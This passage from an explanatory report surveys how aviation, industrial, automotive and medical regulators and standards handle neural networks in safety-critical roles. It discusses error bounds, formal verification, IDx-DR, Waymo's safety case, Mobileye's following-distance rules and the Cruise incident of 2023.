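EASA is more explicit about networks than the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal analysis as an acceptable means of compliance, alongside automatic generation of test data and monitors that run during flight. Its research project MLEAP has studied practical ways to show generalisation and robustness. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no FAA position on formal methods for networks. Under the case-by-case route, an applicant could propose an error bound as part of a means of compliance, but the FAA would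 have to judge the simulation and the verifier as well as the result.

### Industrial and automotive standards

IEC 61508, whose early treatment of AI was brief, has been in its second edition since 2010, and the IEC has been preparing a third. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, gives more useful guidance. It classifies the uses of AI much more finely than the division between advisory and highly dependable roles. At usage level A1, the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, the AI is part of such a system but can't make decisions automatically. Other levels cover AI that developers use only while designing the system, and AI outside the safety function that could still affect it.

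The technical report combines these uses with three classes of technology. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't meet them fully, but developers know of other methods that would supply the missing assurance. For class III, nobody knows of sufficient methods. A small network with a proved error bound would be easier to justify as class II than one with only test results. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so unlike a technical report it can contain requirements.

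Fink and colleagues report that TR 5469, ISO/IEC 24029 (on the robustness of neural networks) and ISO/PAS 8800 (on AI in road vehicles) all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. These recommendations don't oblige anyone to produce a proof.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on two older car standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Most mistakes by neural networks are of this second kind. For example, a camera network that misses a pedestrian at dusk is usually working as designed.

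Process plants have less guidance. Fink and colleagues say that IEC 61511, the industry's functional safety standard, doesn't consider neural networks for safety systems at all. At CERN, researchers have verified selected properties of a network for regulating a cooling tower, including which fan speeds it can command. The network imitates an existing controller that computes its actions by optimisation, so here too engineers can compare it with the original. Such work could support a future safety case, but IEC 61511 doesn't explain how to use it.

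### A medical device that decides

Medical regulators have allowed some software to reach a conclusion without a specialist. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It recommends that a primary care clinic either refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the screening in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

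The evidence was a clinical study of 900 patients at ten clinics. IDx-DR correctly identified 89.5% of the patients without more than mild disease and 87.4% of those with it, so it missed about one affected patient in eight. That failure rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft system, but the disease usually develops slowly, another screening follows, and many patients would otherwise miss their examinations. The FDA could weigh the known rate of misses against those benefits without a limit on how the network behaves on every possible photograph. An error bound would also have been hard to define, because the correct answers came from experts who examined images of the patients' eyes.

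US medical device law is also more flexible about retraining than aviation rules are. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it runs the tests the plan specifies. Durand wants a similar mechanism for aircraft that would allow periodic updates without full recertification.

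### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest case where neural networks aren't restricted to an advisory role. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and by July 2025 its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Neural networks detect other road users, predict their movements and help plan the car's path. Remote staff can send the car guidance, but they don't drive it. Nobody approves each steering or braking command, so an unsafe output can lead directly to a collision.

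Cars are regulated very differently from aircraft. American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve a design before sale. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether software can drive. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires separate permits for testing, deployment and carrying paying passengers. To deploy a vehicle, the manufacturer must describe the vehicle's operational design domain and state that it is satisfied, based on its tests, that the vehicle is safe. The rules don't require an error bound on any network.

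Waymo's published safety case relies on hazard analysis, simulation, tests on closed tracks and driving on public roads, at first with a person ready to take over. This approach can work better for cars than for aircraft because the required level of safety is much lower. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 80 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is one in 2.7 million hours, compared with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 240 million miles without a fatal accident would show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse than human drivers. Accidents with injuries are far more common, so Waymo can compare injury accident rates after far fewer miles.

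Waymo updates its software regularly, so its record combines miles driven by different versions, a weakness that a test of one fixed network wouldn't have. The record is good evidence about how the company develops and checks its cars, but less direct evidence about its latest version. Kurd and Kelly distrusted this kind of process evidence, although Waymo's comes from observed results and not merely from records of good practice. It also applies only to the cities and conditions in which the cars have driven.

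Research on self-driving cars has used proofs, but mostly outside the neural network. In 2017, the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance. Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car reacts within half a second, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The front car may brake at up to 8. The rear car then needs at most 65.4 metres to stop and the front car at least 25, so a gap of 40.4 metres is always enough to prevent a collision.

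This calculation assumes that the car measures the gap exactly. If its networks could overstate the gap by up to 2 metres, the car would have to keep a measured gap of 42.4 metres. Proving that 2-metre error bound would require a complete reference function, which doesn't exist for real traffic. Tests can estimate how often the error exceeds 2 metres, and the safety case has to allow for those larger errors.

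Unlike an aircraft, a car can also stop when its software is uncertain, but stopping can be dangerous, and so can moving afterwards. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver's car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. A tight bound on the steering error wouldn't have prevented this, because the car followed the path its software had planned. Engineers would have had to foresee a person trapped under the car before they could test for that case or write a property that ruled out the movement.
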